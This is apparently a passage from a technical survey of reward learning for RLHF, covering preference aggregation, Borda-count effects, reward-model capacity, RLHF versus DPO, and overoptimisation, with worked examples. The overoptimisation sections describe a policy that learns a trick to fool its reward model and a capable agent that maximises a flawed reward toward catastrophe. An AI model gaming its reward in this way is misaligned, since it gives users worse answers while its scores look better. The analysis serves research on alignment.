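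Incomparability also makes the model harder to fit. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the loss for each comparison is a convex function of the utility difference, meaning that it never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their conditions has a convex loss with two or more objectives. In the table, for example, an answer of "incomparable" has a probability of 92% when the advantages are (4, −4) and, by symmetry, when they are (−4, 4). Its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.08 in both cases. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the probability is 17% and the loss is 1.74, whereas a convex loss could be at most 0.08 there.

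Training can therefore stop at a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error by a term that grows with the share of comparisons people call incomparable. They also give a procedure that finds the best solution for two objectives by solving a limited number of convex problems, but they have no such procedure for three or more.

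Even a perfect fit does not select one policy, because someone still has to decide how much speed to give up for safety. Drago and colleagues show that, for two objectives, maximising any positively weighted average of the learned objectives gives a policy that no other policy can improve on in one objective without doing worse in the other. But the learned objectives may lead to only some of these policies. If the developer assumes too high a value for $\gamma$, the learned objectives conflict less than the real ones do, and the policies that sacrifice most of one objective for the other can be missing.

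## One reward for many people's preferences

A developer who pools comparisons from many people must weigh one person's preferences against another's, and usually does so without noticing. If 60% of choices favour answer A over answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's, whether the split comes from mistakes or firm disagreement.

### Average win rate and average utility

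Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. The identity of the person choosing is one example, and the instructions that person received are another. Write $u(a,z)$ for the utility of answer $a$ in context $z$. A single score for each answer could then be its average utility $\bar u(a)$ or its average win rate $\mathrm{BC}(a)$ against all $n$ answers:

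$$\bar u(a)=\mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)],\qquad \mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac1n\sum_b P(a\succ b)$$

An answer counts as winning half the time against itself. Apart from its scale, the average win rate is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry rewards rank answers by Borda count, not by average utility. They assume that people compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each answer any reward. The main step is short. At the best fit, the predicted wins of each answer must equal its actual wins:

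$$\sum_b P(a\succ b)=\sum_b\sigma(r_a-r_b)$$

The right-hand side increases with $r_a$, so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward.

In the paper's motivating example, a chatbot advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. In most comparisons, users choose other content over information about the grant, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This saves most users a little reading, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

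### Sixty people against forty

Suppose 60 people prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, and 40 prefer B to A by 10 units. B has 340 more units of total utility, but if nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward.

Now suppose people make mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The 60 choose A only 73% of the time, because they have little at stake, while the 40 almost never choose A. A's win rate is

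$$0.6\,\sigma(1)+0.4\,\sigma(-10)\approx 0.44$$

and B gets the higher reward. With a uniform reference model and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives A 98% of the time in the error-free case and 8% of the time in the noisy one. Nobody's preferences have changed.

The result depends on how error-prone people are. We can vary this by multiplying every utility difference by a sensitivity $k$ before putting it into the formula:

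| Sensitivity | A's win rate | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| $k=0.1$ | 42% | B |
| $k=1$ | 44% | B |
| $k=2$ | 53% | A |
| no errors | 60% | A |

However, errors do not reliably correct for strength of preference. If 70 people preferred A by 1 unit and 30 preferred B by 10, A would win 51% of comparisons at $k=1$, although B would have much more total utility. Errors also give careful people more influence than careless people with equally strong preferences.

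Siththaranjan and colleagues identify one case in which the fitted rewards do rank answers by average utility. In that case, the context adds an independent random amount to each answer's utility, with every amount drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. This describes careless mistakes reasonably well, but not groups with opposing tastes, because whatever makes the 60 like A more also makes them like B less.

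They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these. If the 60 preferred A by 10 units and the 40 preferred B by 1, their error-free choices would be exactly the same, but A would have the higher average. (This is the problem that Whitfill and Slocum found with prompts of unequal importance, now with people in place of prompts.)

Average utility is not clearly the better target, because it requires a common unit for different people's utilities and gives the most influence to those who feel most strongly. The Borda count averages an answer's percentile in each person's own ranking, so nobody gains influence by having extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this is a drawback for the low-income students, but note that catering to a minority with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

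### A third answer changes the winner

With more than two answers, the Borda count can also disagree with the majority. Suppose 60 people rank A > B > C, 40 rank B > C > A, and nobody makes mistakes:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 60% | 57% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 100% | 63% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | 50% | 30% | 0 |

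A majority ranks A first, but B gets the highest reward. A gets the higher reward when the data include only A and B. Adding C reverses that order, even though everyone considers C worse than B.

Raters could exploit this by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the 40 really rank B > A > C. If they answer honestly, A has the highest average win rate, at 70%. If they pretend to like A least, they produce the table above and B wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which voting theorists have long known about.

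A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how far the Borda count can be from average utility. Each option was assigned a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was always $a$. From 0.8 upwards, it was either $2a$ or 0 with equal probability, depending on the hidden context. Every option's average utility was therefore $a$, but the fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count. The options at 0.9 and 0.4 have the same Borda count because each wins half its comparisons.

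### Overruling everyone

Ranking by Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference, because an answer that everyone prefers to another has a higher average win rate. But this guarantee assumes that the reward model can give every answer any reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examine linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features. They assume that the features are fixed, that each person's own preferences are also linear in them, and that people supply complete rankings. They test two requirements:

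- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, its reward must be higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce it, the fitted reward must produce it.

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with a broad class of other convex losses, can violate both.

An example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, shows how this happens. Two thirds of raters choose the more helpful answer, one third choose the safer one, and they compare every pair equally often:

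| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.52 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 5 | −5.88 | 0.86 |

Everyone prefers answer 2 to answer 1, but the best linear fit gives answer 2 the lower reward. Its weights are −0.83 for helpfulness and −0.85 for safety. They come close to reproducing the choice rates for the five pairs on which raters disagree, even though they look absurd. Answers 1 and 2 are so similar that getting their order wrong adds almost nothing to the loss.

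Hollender and Kraiczy treat the "voters" as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that an AI judge applies one at a time. Unanimity is more likely among a few principles than among hundreds of people, so the violation seems more relevant in their setting. The error in this example is tiny, and we can't tell from a constructed case how often trained reward models make such mistakes. Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical.

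### More answers, more cycles

The majority's preferences can also form a cycle even if each person ranks the answers consistently. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when at least three people rank $n$ answers at random, the probability of such a cycle is at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. This probability approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, although Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators.

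If three people each rank three answers at random, the majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. If 300 answers are divided into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%. Adding people has much less effect than adding answers. With three answers and a very large number of people, the chance of a cycle is still only about 9%.

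The theorem assumes that people's rankings are independent. The rankings can be uniformly random, or better answers can be more likely to rank highly, as long as the weights controlling this stay within fixed limits. These limits mean that as the number of answers grows, more and more of them must be almost equally good. Real answers to a prompt may instead include a few that nearly everyone prefers to the rest. A cycle among poor answers also does no harm if one good answer beats them all.

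Liu and colleagues also show that, under the same assumptions, the chance that some answer beats each of the others by majority tends to zero as the number of answers, $n$, grows. With three people, it falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. When no answer beats all the others, Nash learning produces a policy that randomizes among several answers.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

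Social choice theorists use distortion to measure how much worse off a bad choice leaves people, which cycles and majorities do not show. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility a rule achieves. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) applies this measure to alignment methods, including those that keep the policy close to a reference model.

In the example with 60 and 40 people, suppose each person's less preferred answer is worth 0. Always giving B is then worth 400 in total and always giving A is worth 60, so the ratio is 6.7. When people choose without error, the ratio has no upper limit. If the 40 preferred B by 1,000 units, A would still win and the ratio would be 667.

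Bradley-Terry errors impose a limit when there are only two answers. Suppose nobody's preference is stronger than $M$ units:

- Someone who prefers A by $g$ units chooses A with a probability of at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac{g}{4}$, because the slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds one quarter.
- Someone who prefers B by $g$ units chooses B with a probability of at least $\tfrac12+\tfrac{g}{2M}\tanh\tfrac M2$, because $\sigma$ curves downwards above zero.

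For A to win at least half of all comparisons, the total excess over one half among A's supporters must be at least as large as the total among B's. It follows that

$$\frac{\text{total utility of always giving B}}{\text{total utility of always giving A}}\;\le\;\frac{M}{2\tanh(M/2)}$$

With $M=10$, the limit is about 5. A population comes close to this if, for example, 95.3% prefer A by 0.1 units and 4.7% prefer B by 10. Since the limit grows with $M$, the rule is least reliable when some people have a lot at stake. It also applies only to two answers. With more, the fitted reward depends on which pairs people compared, as the example with answer C showed.

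### The gap between a group and the shared policy

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measure the cost to each group separately. Their starting point is that the pooled choice rates are a weighted average of the groups' choice rates:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sum_u\eta_u\,P_u(y_1\succ y_2)$$

The alignment gap for group $u$ is the value of the policy that would be best for it minus the value of the policy that RLHF produces, both judged by the group's own reward. If the answers' features are bounded and group $u$ differs more from some other group than any third group does, this gap provably has a positive lower bound. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the feedback, $\eta_u$, becomes smaller.

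They call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward, but the comparison is with a policy tailored to one group. No single policy can be best for two groups that want different things, so any method that gives everyone the same policy will fall short of the tailored policy for at least one group, however many rewards it learns.

In their experiment, a majority of simulated raters preferred film reviews with positive sentiment, and a minority preferred concise ones. A language model trained on the pooled comparisons wrote very positive text but ignored conciseness. A review can be both positive and concise, so this failure was avoidable.

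### Changing the weights or the voting rule

The simplest remedy is to keep the single reward and change how much each comparison counts. Hollender and Kraiczy represent a comparison by the difference between the two answers' features. In the example with four answers, the difference between answers 1 and 4 is more than 500 times as long as the one between answers 1 and 2. Scaling all the differences to the same length would make the unanimous preference count, and answer 2 would get a higher reward than answer 1.

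Equal lengths alone do not guarantee Pareto optimality in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards satisfy it if the comparisons are also spread evenly over all directions in the feature space. They suggest that developers could get closer to an even spread by reweighting comparisons or collecting more, but they have no theorem for the uneven, finite datasets used in practice. Pairwise majority consistency still fails when the spread is even, but they doubt that it is desirable there, because it can require the reward to switch completely from one group's preferences to another's when the first group's share falls from 51% to 49%.

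They also cite work from 2025 that reweights the Bradley-Terry loss to limit the effect of near-duplicate answers. Without this correction, adding many copies of C to the data would help B even more. Because reweighting changes which reward the developer ends up with, though not what a reward can express, it requires a judgement about which comparisons should matter more.

Ge and colleagues instead design a voting rule for linear rewards. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority. It gives first place to the answer with the highest count among those that a linear reward can rank first without reversing any unanimous preference, then fills the remaining places the same way. The rule satisfies both of their requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses a linear program for the same goal, and breaks cycles by dropping some majority preferences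 but never a unanimous one. These rules give every person one equal vote on every pair, so they would choose A in the example with 60 and 40 people, however much the 40 cared.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each answer, so that the model can represent how much people disagree about it. In one version, each answer has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and

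$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, the categorical one, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of reward values.

They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model could not see which criterion applied. The researchers then checked how often it gave a harmful answer a higher score than a safe one, on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into being harmful:

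| Reward model | Comparisons used | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| single score | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| single score | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| single score | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| categorical, average reward | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| categorical, low end of the distribution | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring an answer by the low end of its distribution penalises answers that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. This roughly halved the error rate compared with the ordinary combined model, but lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. The distributions also showed that the combined data mixed two criteria. In the version with means and standard deviations, the answers explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

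These experiments are from 2023, when the models and the tricks were simpler, and the researchers tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them. Avoiding answers that some raters consider terrible makes sense for safety, but for a political question or a joke, the same rule would favour answers that nobody minds over ones that many people value.

### Rewards for groups and the worst-off

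Chakraborty and colleagues learn a separate reward for each of several groups. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which group the feedback came from and refitting each group's reward. A developer can then choose how to combine the rewards. They choose the policy that is best for the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

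The paper reports better results than earlier methods in tests with GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model. Because this objective takes the minimum of averages over many answers, it can represent a preference for mixtures that no trajectory score can represent.

The groups' rewards must be comparable, though. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined in each group's reward, and that constant can change which group is worst off. In the example with 60 and 40 people, suppose again that each person's less preferred answer is worth 0. Without a penalty, the best policy for the worst-off group then gives A 91% of the time, because the 60 have so little to gain. If both answers were worth 10 units more to the 60, the 40 would be worst off under every policy except always giving B, so the rule would choose that policy.

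The table compares several rules, with less preferred answers worth 0:

| Rule | Policy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| highest win rate, no errors | always A | 60 |
| highest average utility | always B | 400 |
| best for the worst-off group | A 91%, B 9% | 91 |
| the same, with each group's utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | A 50%, B 50% | 230 |
| a reward for each user | A for the 60, B for the 40 | 460 |

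Finding the groups requires knowing which choices came from the same person. If each anonymous rater answers only once, firm disagreement between raters looks exactly like random error. Asking each rater the same question twice makes the two easy to tell apart, because people with firm preferences will always repeat their answer, while people who each choose A 60% of the time will repeat their answer only 52% of the time.

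### A reward for each user

The reward can also depend on the user, for example by taking a description of them as an input. The target policy can then give different answers to different people. In the admissions example, the chatbot could mention the grant only to students who are likely to qualify. The reward no longer averages over the context because it isn't hidden, and everyone in the table gets their preferred answer.

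Fitting a separate reward for each user requires enough comparisons from each person, or some way to infer a new user's preferences from those of similar people. It may also require information that a user doesn't want to reveal, such as a student's family income. More importantly, each reward reflects only that user's preferences. This is reasonable for the length of an answer, but not for a request to write a defamatory message about a neighbour. Separate rewards also don't help when everyone has to see the same text, such as a public notice.

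### Can a developer avoid choosing a rule?

One defence of the single reward is that any method has to settle disagreements somehow. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. Even personalisation requires someone to decide which matters are personal. Arrow's impossibility theorem (1951) shows that with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a collective one can always respect unanimous preferences, keep the order of two options independent of the others, and avoid making one person a dictator. The Borda count violates the independence condition, which is why adding C could reverse the order of A and B.

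Defenders can add that a single reward at least makes the compromise explicit, because anyone with access to the model can check which answer scores higher. That is a real advantage over leaving the compromise to the unrecorded habits of the people who write training examples. But the score doesn't show who disagreed with the ranking or how much they cared. Developers trained Bradley-Terry rewards on pooled comparisons for years before Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what those rewards measure when context is hidden. The ranking also depends on how careless the raters were and which pairs they happened to see, and neither is a good reason to favour one group over another.

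A developer can make the rule more explicit by keeping each rater's choices separate, fitting a reward $r_u$ for each group, and training on $\sum_u w_u r_u$ with published weights $w_u$. People could still dispute the weights and the units of the rewards, but those affected could object to a particular number, and the developer could change it without collecting the comparisons again.

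## What a trained reward model can represent

Even when a reward function can express the goal, the developer's reward model may be unable to learn that function, because the network has a fixed architecture and a limited size and learns from a finite number of comparisons.

### Features and a single output

In a typical reward model, the language model turns the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, called features, and a small final part $g$, often just a weighted sum, turns these into the reward:

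$$r(x,y)=g(\phi(x,y))$$

Two answers with identical features must receive identical rewards, because $g$ gets the same input for both. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that people will choose each answer half the time, whatever they prefer. For example, if the features record whether a summary mentions the deadline but not how often, a summary that mentions it once gets the same reward as one that mentions it twice, provided their other features match.

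Identical features are probably rare in a large network, but similar features cause nearly the same problem. If $g$ is a weighted sum, the gap between two rewards is at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the features. With a weight vector of length 5 and features 0.01 apart, the gap is at most 0.05, so the predicted rate of choosing the higher-reward response is at most about 51.2%.

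### Missing features and irreconcilable preferences

Richer features let the reward model distinguish more answers, but it still has to put them all on one scale. Dong and colleagues separate these two sources of error. Let $\bar p$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that have the same features as this one. The excess loss is the reward model's average loss on comparisons minus the lowest loss that any prediction could achieve. It splits exactly into two terms:

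$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^*=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y')))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

The embedding loss comes from information that the features discard, and the agreement cost from preferences that the features reveal but the rewards do not reproduce.

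The proof starts with the excess loss for one pair, which is the divergence of the prediction $\sigma$ from $\bar p$. Each logarithm in this divergence can be written as a sum of two, as in $\log(\bar p/\sigma)=\log(\bar p/\tilde p_\phi)+\log(\tilde p_\phi/\sigma)$. The second logarithm is the same for all pairs with the same features, so averaging over those pairs replaces the $\bar p$ that multiplies it with $\tilde p_\phi$.

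For example, suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, and choose D over each of the others 80% of the time. They compare all six pairs equally often. With the best possible rewards, the losses are:

| What the features distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| D from the rest | 0.028 | 0 | 0.028 |
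| all four answers | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Distinguishing D from A, B and C is clearly worthwhile, but distinguishing those three from one another only moves the remaining loss from one column to the other, because no rewards can fit the cycle of preferences among them.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the total:

$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^*\ge 2e+\tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P_\delta$$

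Here $e$ is the mean squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p_\phi$. $\bar P_\delta$ is a weighted probability that three random answers form a cycle in which every preference is at least $\delta$ above 50%, and $\ell_\delta$ is the log-odds of a preference $\delta$ above 50%. As the features become richer, $e$ never rises. $\bar P_\delta$ can rise or fall, but a lower limit on it never falls. The bound applies to rewards that don't predict a stronger preference for any pair than $\tilde p_\phi$ contains.

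They conclude that both the poorest and the richest features can be worse than something in between. However, if richer features keep every distinction that the poorer ones made, every reward available before remains available, so the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise. Intermediate features can therefore do best only if the fit is imperfect or there is a limit on the rewards. For example, suppose a small sample leads the reward model in the last row of the table to give A, B and C rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The total loss is then 0.065, more than twice what it was when the features could not tell the three apart.

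Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on artificial data and three real datasets. The artificial data came from several types of annotator who partly shared a ranking and partly disagreed in a cyclic pattern. The real datasets were joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench), with features from ready-made sentence encoders. As the number of feature dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. They say the total was "often" lowest at an intermediate dimension, and that this "may be" the case on MT-Bench, but they don't give a count. They fitted the rewards by gradient descent to the complete table of choice rates, so sampling error in the comparisons can't explain the intermediate optimum. That optimum may reflect gradient descent stopping before the best fit.

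Developers usually train the features and the final part together, but this may not find the right balance between the two sources of error. Dong and colleagues analyse repeated rounds in which answers with high rewards become more common in the next round's data. Neither source of error is guaranteed to shrink, and in a ten-round simulation the total loss grew. If each round starts from the previous round's answers, the process can settle only when all the remaining answers have the same reward. With a KL penalty tied to one fixed reference model, training can also settle at a policy whose answers have different rewards.

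### RLHF and DPO with models that are too small

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF if the reward and policy models can both represent what they have to learn. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse what happens when one or both can't. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and judge each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

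Suppose a user asks for the dose of a medicine. Answer A declines to name one and has a reward of 0, B names the right dose and has a reward of 1, and C names a dangerous dose and has a reward of −10. People choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the reference model gives the three answers equally often, and $\beta=1$. A model that is too small cannot tell the two doses apart, so a small reward model gives B and C the same reward and a small policy model gives them with the same probability. The table shows how often each method gives A, B and C:

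| Which model is too small? | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 27%, 73%, 0% | 27%, 73%, 0% |
| policy model | 98%, 1%, 1% | 46%, 27%, 27% |
| reward model | 46%, 27%, 27% | 27%, 73%, 0% |
| both | 46%, 27%, 27% | 46%, 27%, 27% |

When only the policy model is too small, naming a dose has an average reward of −4.5, so the best available policy nearly always declines. RLHF finds that policy because its reward model has learned the true rewards. DPO selects the policy that best predicts people's choices. People choose B over A 73% of the time and C over A almost never, for an average of 37%. This average barely reflects how bad C is, because a choice rate can't fall below zero. As a result, the DPO policy names the dangerous dose in 27% of its answers.

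When only the reward model is too small, DPO does better than RLHF. RLHF's reward model makes the same averaging mistake, and the policy model cannot correct it, while DPO learns the optimal policy directly.

Shi and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. RLHF finds the best policy in its class if the reward model can represent the true reward, and DPO finds the optimal policy if the policy model can represent it. In both cases the other method can do worse. If both models are too small in exactly the same way, the two methods do equally well. If one is less limited than the other, either method can do better.

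Online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's answers, can beat both methods in some tasks where the reward model and the policy model are too small. It doesn't always help when only the policy model is too small. In the dose example, that policy gives B and C equally often, so new comparisons would contain them in the same proportions as before.

In practice, a policy model is probably more likely to be too small than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a complete answer, but a policy has to choose each token before it knows how the answer will end. Suppose answers B and C both start with the word "Take". To choose the first word correctly, the policy must learn the value

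$$q(\text{Take})=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{ending}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

This is 0.31 if the reference model then names the right dose half the time and 0.89 if it does so 90% of the time. The policy's task therefore depends on both the reward and the reference model's behavior. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why developers can often use a fairly small reward model. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion.

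The same mixing can make DPO need more data. In a two-token task where the true reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model's error after $n$ comparisons is at most on the order of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's is at least on the order of $d/n$. These bounds show an advantage for the reward model only when data are scarce. With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=10$, and ignoring constants, the reward model's upper bound is 0.03 and DPO's lower bound is 0.1 after 100,000 comparisons. After 10 million, they are 0.003 and 0.001.

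Shi and colleagues also ran experiments with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They restricted a model by training only some of its layers. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was restricted. It did worse when only the reward model was restricted, and also when both were, probably because the reward model was then the more limited of the two. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model had an advantage over DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer. These results match the theory, but the models are small by current standards.

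### Low error and a bad policy

A reward model can be almost perfect on its training data and still lead to a bad policy, because training changes which answers the reward model has to score. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound on the damage. Let $L$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of answers it was trained on, $J(\pi)$ a policy's true value and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value according to the reward model. Then

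$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le C(\pi)\sqrt{L},\qquad C(\pi)=\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi(x,y)}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

where $D_\pi$ and $D_{\text{train}}$ are the probabilities of each prompt and answer under the policy and in the training data. $C(\pi)$ is 1 if the two distributions are the same, and grows as the policy moves towards answers that were rare in the data.

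Suppose the reference model, which also supplied the training data, gives three kinds of answer. Good answers make up 10% and have a true reward of 0.8, while ordinary ones make up nearly all the rest and have 0.5. One answer in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the reward model, so its predicted reward is 1 but its true reward is 0. The reward model is right about everything else. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, and it misranks about one random pair in 5,000. The optimal policies are:

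| Penalty strength | Trick answers | Predicted average reward | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.01% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.5% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 5% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| $\beta=0.03$ | 44% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| $\beta=0.02$ | 96% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

At $\beta=0.02$, $C(\pi)$ is about 96 and the bound allows a gap of up to 0.96 between predicted and true reward, which is almost exactly the actual gap.

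More comparisons of the same kind of answer would reduce $L$, but the trick is so rare that 1,000 random comparisons have only about an 18% chance of including it. Comparing answers from the current policy would expose it much sooner. Tang and colleagues also show that the effects of changes in prompts and in the policy multiply. A reward model trained on questions from one group of users can therefore become less reliable when another group starts using the system, even if the policy stays the same.

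Real reward models make far more mistakes than this one. Their accuracy on new comparisons typically reaches at most 60% to 75%, according to *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023). Some of the shortfall reflects disagreement between people, which does no harm in itself, but the accuracy figure does not show how much comes from errors that training could exploit.

### Overoptimisation

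In the table, the true reward rises and then falls while the predicted reward keeps rising, a pattern called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2022 by training against a learned reward and judging the results with a stronger reward model instead of people. Lambert and Calandra recount that the pattern was predictable both for PPO and for best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. They also list partial remedies from the next two years, including averaging several reward models and constraining the optimisation.

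Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found that reward models tended to cause overoptimisation if they were accurate on other models' answers but not on those of the policy in training. This fits the bound above, which depends on how much the two sets of answers differ.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study in theory the extreme case of a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed, imperfect reward for outcomes. They give conditions under which this agent produces worse outcomes than one that acts at random, because the random agent is too incompetent to do much harm. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces good outcomes under the same conditions, much as the intermediate penalty does in the table.

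To avoid the bad outcome without such a limit, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Comparisons supply it slowly, since each verdict on a pair chosen in advance carries at most one bit. The argument assumes that nobody corrects the reward as problems appear. Developers who keep collecting comparisons do correct it, though they may not be able to do so quickly enough if a single mistake is very harmful.

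### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be of little use for training, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards and training depends on the gaps between them.

Suppose a policy gives a poor answer and a good answer about half the time each, and almost never gives a third, dreadful answer. Two reward models use the same scale from −1 to 1:

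| | Dreadful answer | Poor answer | Good answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | −1 | 0.99 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Model T | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |

According to the equation that Sinha and colleagues derived, without a KL penalty the log-odds of the good answer over the poor one start rising at a rate of 0.005 under S and 1 under T. The less accurate model, T, therefore improves the policy 200 times as fast at first.

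Razin and colleagues express this through the reward variance, the variance of the rewards of answers drawn from the current policy. It is about 0.000025 for S and 1 for T. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times as long. Training can't speed up quickly after a slow start, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

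They also show how extreme the mismatch between accuracy and speed can be. A perfectly accurate reward model can give nearly the same reward to every answer that the policy is likely to produce, which makes training arbitrarily slow. A reward model that puts one good answer far above the rest and gets the order of all the others wrong can still train the policy quickly, provided that the policy sometimes gives that answer. With 100 possible answers, such a model ranks at most 2% of pairs correctly. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since a high reward for an answer that the policy never gives has no effect on training. (The proofs of these results assume that the policy stores a separate probability for every answer.)

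In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset, UltraFeedback. They made another by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order. Five of the seven rewards they compared were:

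| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| learned from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| true reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. The gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures are rough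 because there were so few reward models, and the squeezed reward was designed to break the link with accuracy.

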